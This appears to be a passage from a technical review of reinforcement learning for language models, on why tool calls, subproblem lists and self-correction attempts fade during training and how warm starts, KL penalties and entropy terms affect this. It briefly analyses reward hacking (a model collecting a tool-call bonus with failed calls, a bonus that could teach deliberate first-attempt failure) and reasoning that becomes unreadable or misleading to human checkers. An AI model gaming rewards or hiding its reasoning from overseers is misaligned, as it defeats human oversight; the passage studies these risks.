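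Filtering out problems with little variation in reward raised a 3B model's average success over four tasks by 6.9 points with PPO. With GRPO, the changes listed for the four tasks average about 2.4 points, although the paper's table gives the average as 3.7. GRPO did worse with filtering on FrozenLake, where some differences in reward come from the slippery ice rather than from better reasoning.

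Relevance and success can also come apart, as four Sokoban runs show:

| Problems kept for training | Best success rate | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% |
| Highest reward variance, up to 90% of the total | 38% | 84% |
| Selected by response length | 16% | 91% |
| Reward variance at least 20% of the highest | 45% | 36% |

The run with the most recognizable reasoning had the lowest success rate, and the run with the least recognizable reasoning had the highest. Reasoning can contain enough detail to show which puzzle it was written for without helping the agent solve it. For example, an agent that copied out the position of every box and then moved at random would have nearly perfect retrieval accuracy. In the most successful run, the agent may have chosen good moves directly from the puzzle, with little help from the reasoning it wrote first.

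## Warm starts and staged training

The remedies described so far change the reward. Other methods mostly keep the same reward but change the initial model or train different parts of the system at different times.

In the gradient derived earlier, p(1 − p)(V_use − V_direct), a warm start raises p, the share of rollouts that contain the wanted behaviour. It usually also raises V_use, the success rate of those rollouts.

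Suppose a model calls a tool in 2% of rollouts and succeeds in 30% of those, while its direct answers succeed 50% of the time. Only about 15% of groups of eight rollouts contain a tool call, so GRPO can rarely compare tool use with direct answering. If a warm start raises the frequency of tool calls to 60%, about 98% of groups contain both kinds of rollout. Whether tool use then grows depends on how often the tool calls succeed. If they succeed 55% of the time, the gradient is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.50) = +0.012, and tool use grows. If they succeed 45% of the time, the gradient is −0.012, which is about three times the downward push before the warm start.

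A warm start that makes a behaviour common without making it good enough can therefore speed up its decline. But the model also practises with the tool thirty times as often, so using the tool may become better than answering directly before it disappears. A very thorough warm start gives the model more time to improve its tool use. At a frequency of 99%, p(1 − p) is about a twenty-fifth of its maximum, because the model seldom samples the direct answers that might replace the tool.

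On some tasks, reinforcement learning fails without a warm start. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), where an agent uses tools over many turns to complete tasks, the reward for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 fell to almost zero under GRPO and stayed there, but training was stable after a warm start. *ReasonSTL* (2026) gives the usual explanation, that a short warm start makes valid tool calls and readable output more likely in early rollouts.

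Combining the two kinds of training can also work better than using either alone. In *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter vision model scored 75.3 on the CVBench test with reinforcement learning alone, 77.9 with a warm start alone and 83.8 with both. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that a little supervised training on habits such as setting subgoals and backtracking let even models that had lacked those habits improve under reinforcement learning. Its first experiments used data from a single number game, which may limit how far the result generalises.

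### Starting data with many tool calls

*ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied what the examples in a warm start should look like. The concern was "interaction collapse", in which a model stops spreading its tool use over many turns and instead reasons at length by itself, then runs a little code to check an answer it already has.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, from five starting points:

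| Starting point | Tool use during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No warm start | Stayed minimal |
| No warm start, and correct answers count only with a tool call | Rose, then often fell back to shallow checks |
| Examples from ReTool | Rose, then dropped to a low level |
| Examples from DemyAgent | Reached about four calls |
| 45,000 new examples | Stayed high |

The second row shows a quantity constraint that requires at least one call, and the result was much as expected from the earlier analysis of empty outputs. Most of the ReTool and DemyAgent examples contain only one or two calls. ReTool built its examples by replacing some of the calculations in finished text solutions with code, so they largely keep the structure of text-only reasoning. Neither set led to better final results than no warm start.

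Zhang, He and colleagues took the new examples from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and kept only those with a correct answer and no failed tool calls. After a similarly clean warm start, Su and colleagues' Pixel Reasoner learned to collect a bonus for calling the tool even though the calls failed. Zhang, He and colleagues' reward contains no such bonus.

They then divided the 45,000 examples by number of calls and repeated the training from each subset:

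| Tool calls per example | Examples | Rank on AIME 2025 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Any number | 45,000 | 2 |
| At most 5 | 37,000 | 3 |
| At most 1 | 22,000 | 4 |

The smallest set of examples gave the best results. During reinforcement learning, tool use stayed close to the pattern in the starting examples, and the model that began with the most tool calls also kept the highest entropy. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) warns that supervised warm starts quickly reduce entropy and narrow exploration, but the choice of examples may lessen these effects.

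However, the sets also differ in size and perhaps in difficulty. With six passes through the data in batches of 128, the 4,000 examples give about 190 supervised updates and the full set about 2,100. Fewer updates might by themselves leave the model with more entropy. Size can't explain the whole ranking, because the full set beat both of the sparser ones, but a random sample of 4,000 examples would have been a better control. Problems that take nine calls may also be harder, and the paper compares the difficulty of its examples with ReTool's, not between subsets.

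The final recipe starts from the 4,000 examples. These are its average scores, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Beyond-AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without tools | 76.7 | 72.7 | 48.1 | 43.6 |
| After the warm start | 62.5 | 54.6 | 43.3 | 27.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.3 | 85.0 | 73.3 | 53.9 |
| The same, with a 90,000-token budget | 85.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 | 61.7 |

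On AIME 2025, the warm start lowered accuracy by 18 points, and reinforcement learning then raised it by 30. Anyone choosing a starting model by its immediate accuracy would have rejected the warm-started model. The table doesn't show how much of the final gain comes from the warm start, though, because the original model had no interpreter.

Zhang, He and colleagues limited the context to 18,000 tokens in the first stage of reinforcement learning. The average number of calls fell and then levelled off while accuracy recovered. For the second stage, they raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and removed problems that the model always solved. Calls, response length and accuracy then rose. Either change could have caused these increases, since a longer context leaves room for more calls and harder problems give the model more use for them.

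The number of calls allowed in training also affects test scores. A model trained with at most 10 calls scored 51.5% on AIME 2025 when allowed two calls at test time and 77.7% when allowed 256. A model trained with up to 50 calls scored 32.3% and 83.0% under the same limits.

### A warm start that lasted seven steps

A warm start was much less successful in *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, answers questions about long videos. It first sees an overview of up to 64 frames and can then request closer looks at several parts of the video at once. The warm start raised the average number of requests per rollout from 0.45 to 2.5, but under ordinary GRPO it fell almost to zero within seven steps.

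Adding more examples of parallel requests to the warm start produced a more accurate starting model, which then made no requests during reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the better model could answer from the overview alone. In terms of the gradient, this would mean the warm start had raised V_direct as well as V_use.

Their remedy is to lower V_direct by drawing the number of overview frames for each question at random from 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, so that some questions are hard to answer without a closer look. This change alone kept requests at 1.36 per rollout. The full method, which also rewards well-formed output and tool calls, averaged 0.21 requests.

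These counts come from training rollouts, in which random sampling often broke the format of the requests. Without random sampling, the finished model made requests on at least 99.6% of the questions in every test set, despite the average of 0.21 in training. The near-zero count under ordinary GRPO may therefore overstate how much of the behaviour the model had lost.

### Distillation before DAC-RL

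Liang and colleagues also tried a warm start for divide-and-conquer reasoning. They had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, answer each of 3,000 hard mathematics problems in both styles. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on all 6,000 answers for five passes. The table gives average pass@1, then pass@32, on the four competition sets.

| Stage | Chain of thought | Divide and conquer |
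|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7 / 72.1 | 40.2 / 71.9 |
| After the warm start | 43.4 / 74.8 | 46.4 / 76.2 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 52.2 / 79.7 | 53.5 / 82.1 |

The warm start alone brought divide and conquer to 46.4%, slightly above the 46.1% that the main DAC-RL run reached without a warm start. A few thousand examples were apparently enough to teach the model much of what it had learned about this style through reinforcement learning.

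The warm start also helped the baseline. Chain-of-thought training had lowered the original model's pass@1, but after the warm start it raised pass@1 by 8.8 points, compared with 7.1 for divide and conquer. Divide and conquer's lead at pass@1 therefore shrank from 3.0 points to 1.3 during reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues write that the divide-and-conquer model gained more, but this is true only of pass@32, where its lead grew from 1.4 points to 2.4.

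The paper doesn't test whether a warm start makes it unnecessary to require a minimum number of subproblems, since the later reinforcement learning uses the same division reward as before. A warm start might do so, because dividing a problem lowered the success rate by 2.5 points before the warm start and raised it by 3.0 points afterwards, so a plain outcome reward would begin to favour useful lists of subproblems.

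But the division reward requires only one correct solution in eight. A list passes 98.9% of the time on a problem with a success rate of 43.4%, and 99.3% at a success rate of 46.4%. A difference this small would hardly affect the policy, so its lists could still drift towards being empty. A run with the warm start and no minimum would show whether they do.

### Holding the first attempt still

A similar collapse appeared earlier in research on self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a problem, told it there might be an error, and asked it to answer again. The first attempt is the intermediate output. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, both attempts became more accurate, but the model soon learned not to change its answer.

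On the training problems, a policy can earn the same reward by repairing its mistakes or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it. Supervised training had the same trouble. One version, trained on both corrected answers and answers that were already right, never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first maximises

r_2 − β · KL(first attempt, starting model)

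where r_2 is 1 if the second attempt is correct and 0 if not, and the KL term penalises changes in how the model writes its first attempt. Since the first attempt can't improve much, the model has to earn its reward by correcting it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r_2 − r_1) to the second attempt's reward, so fixing a mistake earns extra and spoiling a right answer is costly.

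The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |

Each part added about two points, or roughly ten problems. The change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points, but 14.4 of them came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, though it had fewer wrong answers left to correct. The programming results are better evidence of learned correction. On HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected wrong answers on 15.2% of the problems after training, up from 7.9%, and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 3.0%, down from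 4.9%.

The bonus would teach a model to fail its first attempt on purpose if that attempt were rewarded with the total for both. With α = 10, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns a total of 11, while two right ones earn 2. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* that SCoRe scores each attempt separately, which removes most of this incentive.

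They also found that SCoRe's first stage can fail in small models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty on the first attempt exploded and the reward fell to zero. Of the model's wrong second answers, 93% were nearly identical to its first answers, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cho and colleagues suggest that training then can't change the second attempt without also changing the first, which incurs the penalty. A warm start on examples where the two attempts differ prevented the failure, which supports their explanation.

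Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, later ran SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. It raised the accuracy of first answers from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. But when another model argued against a correct answer, the trained models gave it up nearly as often as the original models did.

### Training two stages together or in turn

DAC-RL trains one policy to divide problems and solve the parts at the same time, while DecompRL trains the decomposing copy of its model and keeps the solving copy frozen. With a frozen solver, the value of a given list stays constant, so a rising reward means the lists are improving. The solver also can't learn to ignore the lists. The drawback is that it can't learn to use them, so a good list earns no extra reward if the solver can't already use it.

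Joint training lets both skills improve, but it can also erase the solver's advantage from having a good list. For example, a solver might succeed 60% of the time with a good list and 50% with an empty one. If it improves to 70% with either, the average reward rises, but writing a good list no longer earns more than writing an empty one. Alternating between the two stages doesn't rule this out, but the end of each round of solver training is a natural point to check the gap. Freezing the solver doesn't fully protect against collapse, since DecompRL's decompositions shrank anyway.

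SCoRe comes closest to a controlled comparison. Skipping its first stage, so that both attempts were trained jointly from the start, halved the gain from the second attempt.

A third arrangement never trains one of the roles directly. Abbasloo and Cheng have the model answer, argue against its own answer, and then decide. Training covers the answer and the decision but not the counter-argument, so the model gets no reward for making its objections weaker. The counter-argument can still change, because all three steps use the same parameters. Excluding a list of subproblems from training in the same way would remove the direct pressure towards empty lists, but also any direct pressure to improve them.

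Introducing rewards one at a time doesn't always work. Yang and colleagues trained with only a format reward for 160 steps, planning to add an accuracy reward later, but the format score stayed at 0.13.

### What a distance penalty can preserve

Many recipes subtract β · KL(π ‖ π_0) from the reward, where π is the policy, π_0 the starting model and β the penalty's weight. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

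π*(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

With the penalty, two outputs with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model. The penalty therefore opposes the random drift that can remove a harmless intermediate output.

In principle it protects even more. In the earlier example, the share of decomposing rollouts fell from 80% to about 35% at β = 0.01 because the success rates stayed fixed at 50% for decomposing rollouts and 52% for the others. A perfectly flexible policy could learn exactly which complete rollouts are correct. Both success rates would approach 100%, and the share of decomposing rollouts would settle at 0.8 × 0.50 / (0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.52), or about 79%.

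Real models aren't that flexible. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested toy policies in which each token depends only on the one before. Training with the penalty made nearly all outputs valid, but entropy collapsed towards zero from all eight starting models. Other policies of the same kind are much closer to the ideal distribution, but the best by one measure produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

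The usual penalty also does little to stop a behaviour from disappearing completely, because it averages over what the trained model writes, where a lost behaviour no longer appears. Dropping a behaviour with a starting share of p adds at most −ln(1 − p) to the penalty before multiplying by β, which is 0.69 for a behaviour in half of all rollouts and 0.05 for one in 5% of them. At β = 0.001, dropping a tool used half the time adds 0.0007 to the penalty, while a two-point advantage for direct answers adds 0.01 to the reward.

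*ARMOR* (2026) found this pattern in practice. Raising β greatly reduced the distance in this direction, but the distance in the other direction, which averages over the starting model's outputs, shrank much more slowly. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses the distance in that direction as the penalty, which keeps training the policy on the starting model's solutions. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that this penalty also fails if the rewards are large enough.

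Neither direction directly protects the use of an intermediate output. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a few answer tokens incurs a much smaller penalty than changing a long plan. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this argument about training without known answers, where the model can earn reward just by agreeing with itself. It suggests that a policy could keep the wording of its plans while its answers stop depending on them.

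A stronger penalty can also stop the model from learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the penalty with replaying earlier correct solutions on a small Qwen model. On one task, where the starting model already gave varied answers, β = 0.3 kept far more variety than replay and gave a slightly higher pass@8. On another, pass@8 was 21% with the penalty and 82% with replay. In *PrAg-PO*, raising β to 0.04 delayed training collapse but gave much lower accuracy.

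One compromise is to let the penalty fade during training. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the model's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 steps. A small penalty early in training slowed the fall, and accuracy kept improving for longer. But if the model still does worse with an intermediate output than with a direct answer when the penalty fades, training will again favor dropping the intermediate output.

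The choice of reference model matters as much as the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. If the reference model never divides problems, the penalty discourages the trained model from dividing them, so after a warm start the reference should be the warm-started model. Zhang, He and colleagues used no penalty, to avoid restricting exploration early in training, and their model kept using its tool.

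## When losing the intermediate output does no harm

A model can become more accurate while an intermediate output disappears, yet still end up less accurate than if it had kept the output. A single run's accuracy curve can't show whether this happened, so the evidence has to come from comparing runs with and without the output.

### The visual agent that stopped cropping

Kim and colleagues started from Mini-o3, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that could already crop and enlarge parts of an image. They trained it on 1,200 questions about spatial relations, such as which of two objects is higher or which one a man is facing. They tested it on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 multiple-choice questions about ordinary photographs, and averaged its accuracy over eight sampled answers per question. The objects in these questions range from tiny to large, so a close-up should help with some questions but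 not others.

| Training | Tool-use ratio, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (Mini-o3) | about 20% | 54.5 |
| Ordinary | 20% to 2% | 59.2 |
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1 |
| Bonus for correct answers with a crop | 20% to 100% | 59.9 |
| Entropy regularisation | 20% to 3% | 62.9 |
| Entropy regularisation, tool banned | 0% | 57.8 |

Ordinary training raised accuracy by 4.7 points even though the model almost stopped using the cropping tool. The model that couldn't crop gained 3.6 points, so about three-quarters of the improvement didn't need the tool. When Kim and colleagues repeated ordinary training with 6,000 questions from another dataset, the tool-use ratio started at about 40% and again fell almost to zero.

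### Entropy regularisation

The best result came from adding a reward for varied output to the training objective:

J = J_GRPO + λ · H

Here H is the policy's average entropy per token over whole rollouts. A fixed weight λ worked badly, because small values had no effect and large ones led to mixed languages and repetitive loops. Kim and colleagues therefore recalculated the weight at every step:

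λ = 0.03 × max(0.9 − current entropy, 0)

The weight is 0.012 at an entropy of 0.5 and zero at 0.9 or above, so the term acts only when the policy is becoming too predictable.

Rollouts were more varied with the entropy term, both in their reasoning and in their crops. The number of distinct phrases of three to six tokens in the reasoning before each crop fell under ordinary training and under the tool bonus, and stayed higher with the entropy term. In 50 rollouts per training question, sampled at step 40, the crops also overlapped less with the entropy term. The average overlap, measured as the area two crops share divided by the area they cover together, was 0.494 with the term and 0.554 under ordinary training. The crops matched the nouns in the question equally well in both cases. For a question about whether a man faces a dressing room or a baby, the model from ordinary training mostly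 cropped the man's upper body, while the model trained with the entropy term also cropped the stroller.

These measurements confirm that the entropy term worked as designed. They don't show that varied crops caused the higher accuracy, because the term also made the text more varied and the reasoning longer.

### Results on other tasks

Kim and colleagues tested the same models on CV-Bench-3D, which has 1,200 questions about depth and distance. Mini-o3 scored 77.6% before the spatial training. Ordinary training lowered this to 76.7% and the tool bonus lowered it to 74.5%, while entropy regularisation raised it to 78.8%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so only the drop under the tool bonus is large relative to this error. All four scores are below the 82.9% that another paper reports for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model Mini-o3 was built from.

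They also repeated the training with OpenThinkIMG, an agent with tools for reading text, detecting objects and outlining regions, on questions about medical scans from a dataset called VQA-RAD. Tool use again faded under ordinary training and entropy regularisation, and the tool bonus again drove it close to 100%. Accuracy was 46.3% with ordinary training, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with entropy regularisation. These figures match 209, 213 and 220 correct answers out of 451, the size of the dataset's standard test set, so the order could easily be due to chance. The replication of the fading is more convincing. No run banned the tools, so the experiment can't show whether early tool use helped.

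### Tools as scaffolding

Kim and colleagues suggest that early tool use works like scaffolding, in that the model keeps what it learns from its crops after it stops making them. Access to the tool added 1.1 points without entropy regularisation (59.2% compared with 58.1%) and 5.1 points with it (62.9% compared with 57.8%).

The 1.1-point difference is too small to support the idea. Kim and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, and sampling eight answers per question doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a sense of how large such differences can be in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with a crop tool and, in separate runs, without it, then tested 21 checkpoints of each run without the tool. Matching checkpoints from the two runs differed by an average of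 1.75 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.91 for Qwen3-VL-8B, although the final gaps were only 0.8 and 0.3.

This experiment also directly tests scaffolding. If practice with the tool had lasting benefits, the models trained with it should have done better when tested without it. Qwen2.5-VL finished at 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 68.1% and 67.8%. Ordinary training therefore shows no clear scaffolding effect in either study.

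The 5.1-point difference is harder to dismiss. Both figures are the best scores from their runs, so picking the best checkpoint should favour neither. Kim and colleagues also tried entropy regularisation for only the first 60 steps and reached 62.5%, which suggests that early exploration matters most. But they don't report the same run with the tool banned, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the crops from that of more varied text.

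The 3.7-point lead over ordinary training is less certain, because it compares the entropy-regularised run's peak of 62.9% with the 59.2% at which the ordinary run settled. The scoring adds some doubt too, because the language model that judged which option each response chose disagreed with human checkers on 3 of 128 responses from the ordinary run and 7 of 128 from the entropy-regularised run. If all seven errors favoured the entropy-regularised run, they could account for its whole lead, though errors in both directions are more likely.

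The ban may also have hindered the model for reasons unrelated to missing evidence. Ma and colleagues found that describing a crop tool in the prompt while forbidding its use lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. Kim and colleagues enforced their ban by blocking the tags that open a crop. If their prompt still described the tool, the banned model had to learn to ignore it. A better control would let the model call the tool but have the tool return a random part of the image, which would keep the format and remove only the useful evidence.

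Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*. They used the same recipe to train one model that received its crops and another that received a fixed line of text in place of every crop. The model that received real crops stopped calling its tool by step 300. The other still called it on about 75% of test questions at step 800, although the calls had never returned an image. Again, the tool-use ratio doesn't show whether a tool is useful.

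It is also unclear whether the fading in this experiment did harm. Between the start of reinforcement learning and step 800, the score of the model that stopped calling its tool fell from 78.5% to 75.4% on V* and rose from 69.3% to 76.6% on HR-Bench 4K. The model without images finished at 81.7% on V* and 73.9% on HR-Bench 4K, so each model was ahead on one test. Shao and colleagues ran each version only once, and V* has only 191 questions.

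### What a model can absorb from a tool

Scaffolding can work only if the model could, in principle, do the tool's job itself. A vision model usually shrinks a large image before processing it, so a crop from the original may contain details that the model never received. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running the tool on the reduced image instead. If the tool's output still corrects the model's answer, the information was already in the model's input and the tool only helped to extract it; otherwise, the tool had supplied information that the model lacked.

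They then trained models with and without tools, four times each. Accuracy with tools peaked at 0.76 and then declined, while accuracy without tools had reached 0.72 and was still improving. They also measured the share of questions that the tool-trained model could answer without its tool and the other model could not. This share peaked at about 19% and fell to 14% when the information was already in the input, and stayed near 2% when it wasn't.

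These percentages probably overstate how much the model absorbed. If two models each solve half of a set of questions independently, 25% of the questions will count as absorbed even if the model learned nothing from the tool. The 2% figure is a weak control for this, because neither model can answer many of those questions without a tool. Ma and colleagues' result suggests that the opposite case, where only the model trained without tools succeeds, is about as common.

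The distinction is sound, since training can't recover details that the input doesn't contain. It also helps explain Kim and colleagues' result, because their test photographs come from MS-COCO, where images are usually about 640 pixels wide and a crop rarely reveals much that the model hasn't already received. Fading would be more worrying on 8K images. By the same reasoning, a model could learn to do without listing subproblems, because a list adds no outside information, but it would still need to search for today's news.

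Cui and colleagues also tried to induce the transfer deliberately. Over 500 training steps, their system withholds the tool's output more and more often. The model then has to write a prediction of the missing output, and is rewarded for being close. This model averaged 74.3 across benchmarks without its tools. Cutting off the tools abruptly at step 250 gave 72.5, penalizing each call gave 71.9, and ordinary training without tools gave 70.8. The full method also trains the model to imitate reasoning based on the real outputs, so gradual withdrawal explains only part of its lead, but penalizing calls alone was clearly less effective.

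### Fewer and more deliberate tool calls

Tool use can also decline without disappearing. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, trained models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to use a code interpreter on mathematics, science and programming problems. Their weaker models reasoned briefly and called the interpreter often, and many calls failed. The strongest models reasoned for longer before each call, and over 70% of their calls succeeded. They made fewer calls even though the reward included a bonus of 0.1 for each one.

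Yu and colleagues conclude that the quality of calls matters more than their number. However, the models they compare also differ in how they were trained. The most successful recipe allowed larger updates and penalised overlong responses. Qwen3-4B scored 68.1% on AIME 2025 with this recipe, compared with 40.9% with the baseline recipe. A better model may need fewer calls. An experiment would have to change only the number of calls to show that making fewer improves accuracy.

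In the warm-start experiments in *ASTER*, by contrast, the examples with at least nine calls gave the best final model. Those examples contained no failed calls, so the two findings are compatible if what matters is whether the calls work. Neither finding supports a fixed target for the number of calls.

Yu and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model already trained to reason at length. It rarely called the interpreter at first, and its average number of calls then fell to zero. The interpreter may well have been worth keeping, even though the model began with high accuracy, because the same model became much more accurate in *ASTER* after learning to make many calls.

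### Tests for harmless fading

Comparing normal training with a run that bans the intermediate output from the start shows whether early use helped. The run with the ban needs the same amount of training and a prompt that doesn't mention the output. If the expected difference is only a point or two, both setups need several runs. The comparison can't show whether continued use would have helped. With tool use, for example, a model whose use fades may miss the same benefit as a model that never had the tool.

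Restoring the output at test time addresses that question. If the model still calls a tool, testing the same model with and without access is enough. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this with six vision models in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. DeepEyes scored 83.3% on V* both ways, so removing its tool would do no harm there. The likely reason is that training improved the model's accuracy without the tool. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the DeepEyes training, that accuracy rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, although the model was still calling the tool on most questions.

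A tool can also help on some questions even when it makes no difference to overall accuracy. Ma and colleagues split a tool's effect into the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it spoils. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time without its tool, and the tool corrects a tenth of the wrong answers (adding 4 points) but spoils a fifteenth of the right ones (losing 4 points). Accuracy stays at 60%, but a model that called the tool only when it helped would reach 64%.

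If the model no longer calls the tool, giving it access again changes nothing. The tester then has to supply the output, for example by adding the correct close-up to the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did when they selected training questions. If the missing output is a list of subproblems, the tester could paste in one generated by the model before fine-tuning. Higher accuracy with the supplied output would show that the model could still benefit from it.

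Ma and colleagues' manual check suggests that such missed benefits are common. They looked at 370 cases in which Qwen2.5-VL failed a question without its tool, both before and after training, and still failed when the tool was available. In 271 of them, the trained model hadn't called the tool. Two of the researchers examined 100 of these 271 and judged that the model should have called it in 82. A call wouldn't always have fixed the answer, though. In the 99 cases where the model did call the tool, it cropped the wrong place 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times.

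Harder problems are an important test because a model may need an intermediate output there even if it doesn't on the training questions. Wang and colleagues found that Mini-o3, the model Kim and colleagues started from, gained 5.5 points from its tool on V* but 21.3 on VisualProbe, a harder set of search questions. Part of the larger gain reflects Mini-o3's low VisualProbe score without cropping, which was 33.7% compared with 42.9% for DeepEyes. With its tool, Mini-o3 reached 55.0%. Kim and colleagues don't report how their trained models do on such questions. If those models also answer them directly, losing the intermediate output could do serious harm in visual search, even though it looks harmless on 3DSRBench.

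A larger token budget can also change whether an intermediate output appears useful. Decugis and colleagues' decompositions overtook ordinary training only when the model could generate tens of thousands of tokens per problem. Pass@k should be measured alongside pass@1 because some intermediate outputs mainly widen the search. When Liang and colleagues' model stopped working through its subproblems one by one, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose, so that loss looks harmless. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the two more successful recipes raised both average accuracy and pass@32, while the baseline recipe raised accuracy but lowered pass@32.

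Showing that losing the output does no harm requires a comparison with a similar model that kept it. Cui and colleagues show that their model stays ahead of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B up to pass@256, but any part of the training could explain that lead. Pass@k is also nearly useless for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options gives a pass@8 of 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. For a benchmark like 3DSRBench, harder questions and supplied close-ups would be better tests.

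## Intermediate outputs kept for human readers

People may rely on a plan or a list of subproblems to check a model's work, but accuracy figures don't measure whether it is still useful for that purpose.

A helpfulness constraint doesn't prevent the loss either, because its solver is a model, often the one that wrote the list. Suppose solutions are correct 72% of the time when the list is in shorthand that only the model can follow, and 70% of the time when it is in plain sentences. A reward for average accuracy then favours the shorthand. DAC-RL's at-least-one reward would accept both lists almost every time, so it wouldn't preserve the plain one.

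A readable output can also mislead. When Liang and colleagues' model solved a whole problem under its first heading, someone who read only the headings would have thought the model had followed the plan.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed). Neither score measures whether the reasoning influenced the model's output, so a model could do well on both with an explanation it didn't use.

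### Decomposition as a source of supervision

Researchers proposed splitting problems up to support human oversight years before DAC-RL. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced Iterated Amplification, a method for training models on questions too large for a person to answer or grade. A person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. As the model improves, it can take on harder subquestions, so the person can use it to answer harder questions.

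They tested this on five toy tasks, using a program in place of the person. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. One could find its place after eight shuffles, for example, by asking where it is after four, and then where an item in that place goes after four more. The method needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while training directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

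The finished model answers a question without breaking it into parts. Christiano and colleagues write that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training", so the intermediate output disappears by design. People can use the decomposition to supervise training, but not to check the finished model's new answers.

### Splitting the task by a fixed rule

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise whole novels and kept the intermediate summaries. A program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins the summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This repeats until one summary of the whole book remains. People compare pairs of summaries, and their choices train a reward model.

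The policy can't skip or merge passages, because it doesn't choose which passages to summarize. Each summary is also its own training episode, and no reward passes between levels, so a good top-level summary can't reinforce lower-level summaries that only the policy can use. The policy could still write an empty summary, but a person comparing it with a real one would reject it.

The split makes checking much faster. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same kind of data without the split would be over 50 times as expensive per example, because someone would have to read the entire book. A reader who doubts a claim in the final summary can also trace it back to a passage.

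The drawback is that the summaries can lose context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance, and the model summarised this as a marriage proposal. People graded each summary only against the text it was made from, so the model got no reward for keeping a small detail that becomes important 200 pages later. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, and their average score was well below that of human summaries, although the limits of GPT-3 probably explain part of that gap.

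A fixed rule also works only when a program can divide the task without regard to its meaning. A program can split a novel by length, but no such rule would produce useful subproblems from the problem with 5/a = b + c.

### Rewards for readable reasoning

Where the policy has to choose its own steps, developers can add a reward for readability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that trained only on rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right tags. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, DeepSeek added a language reward:

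language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

Reasoning with a fifth of its words in another language lowers the reward by 0.2. If a correct answer adds 1, this much mixing raises the expected reward only when it increases the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7B model. The language consistency of the reasoning gradually declined without the reward and remained stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. That loss is small, but the constraint is also weak, because fluent English unrelated to the answer would earn the full reward.

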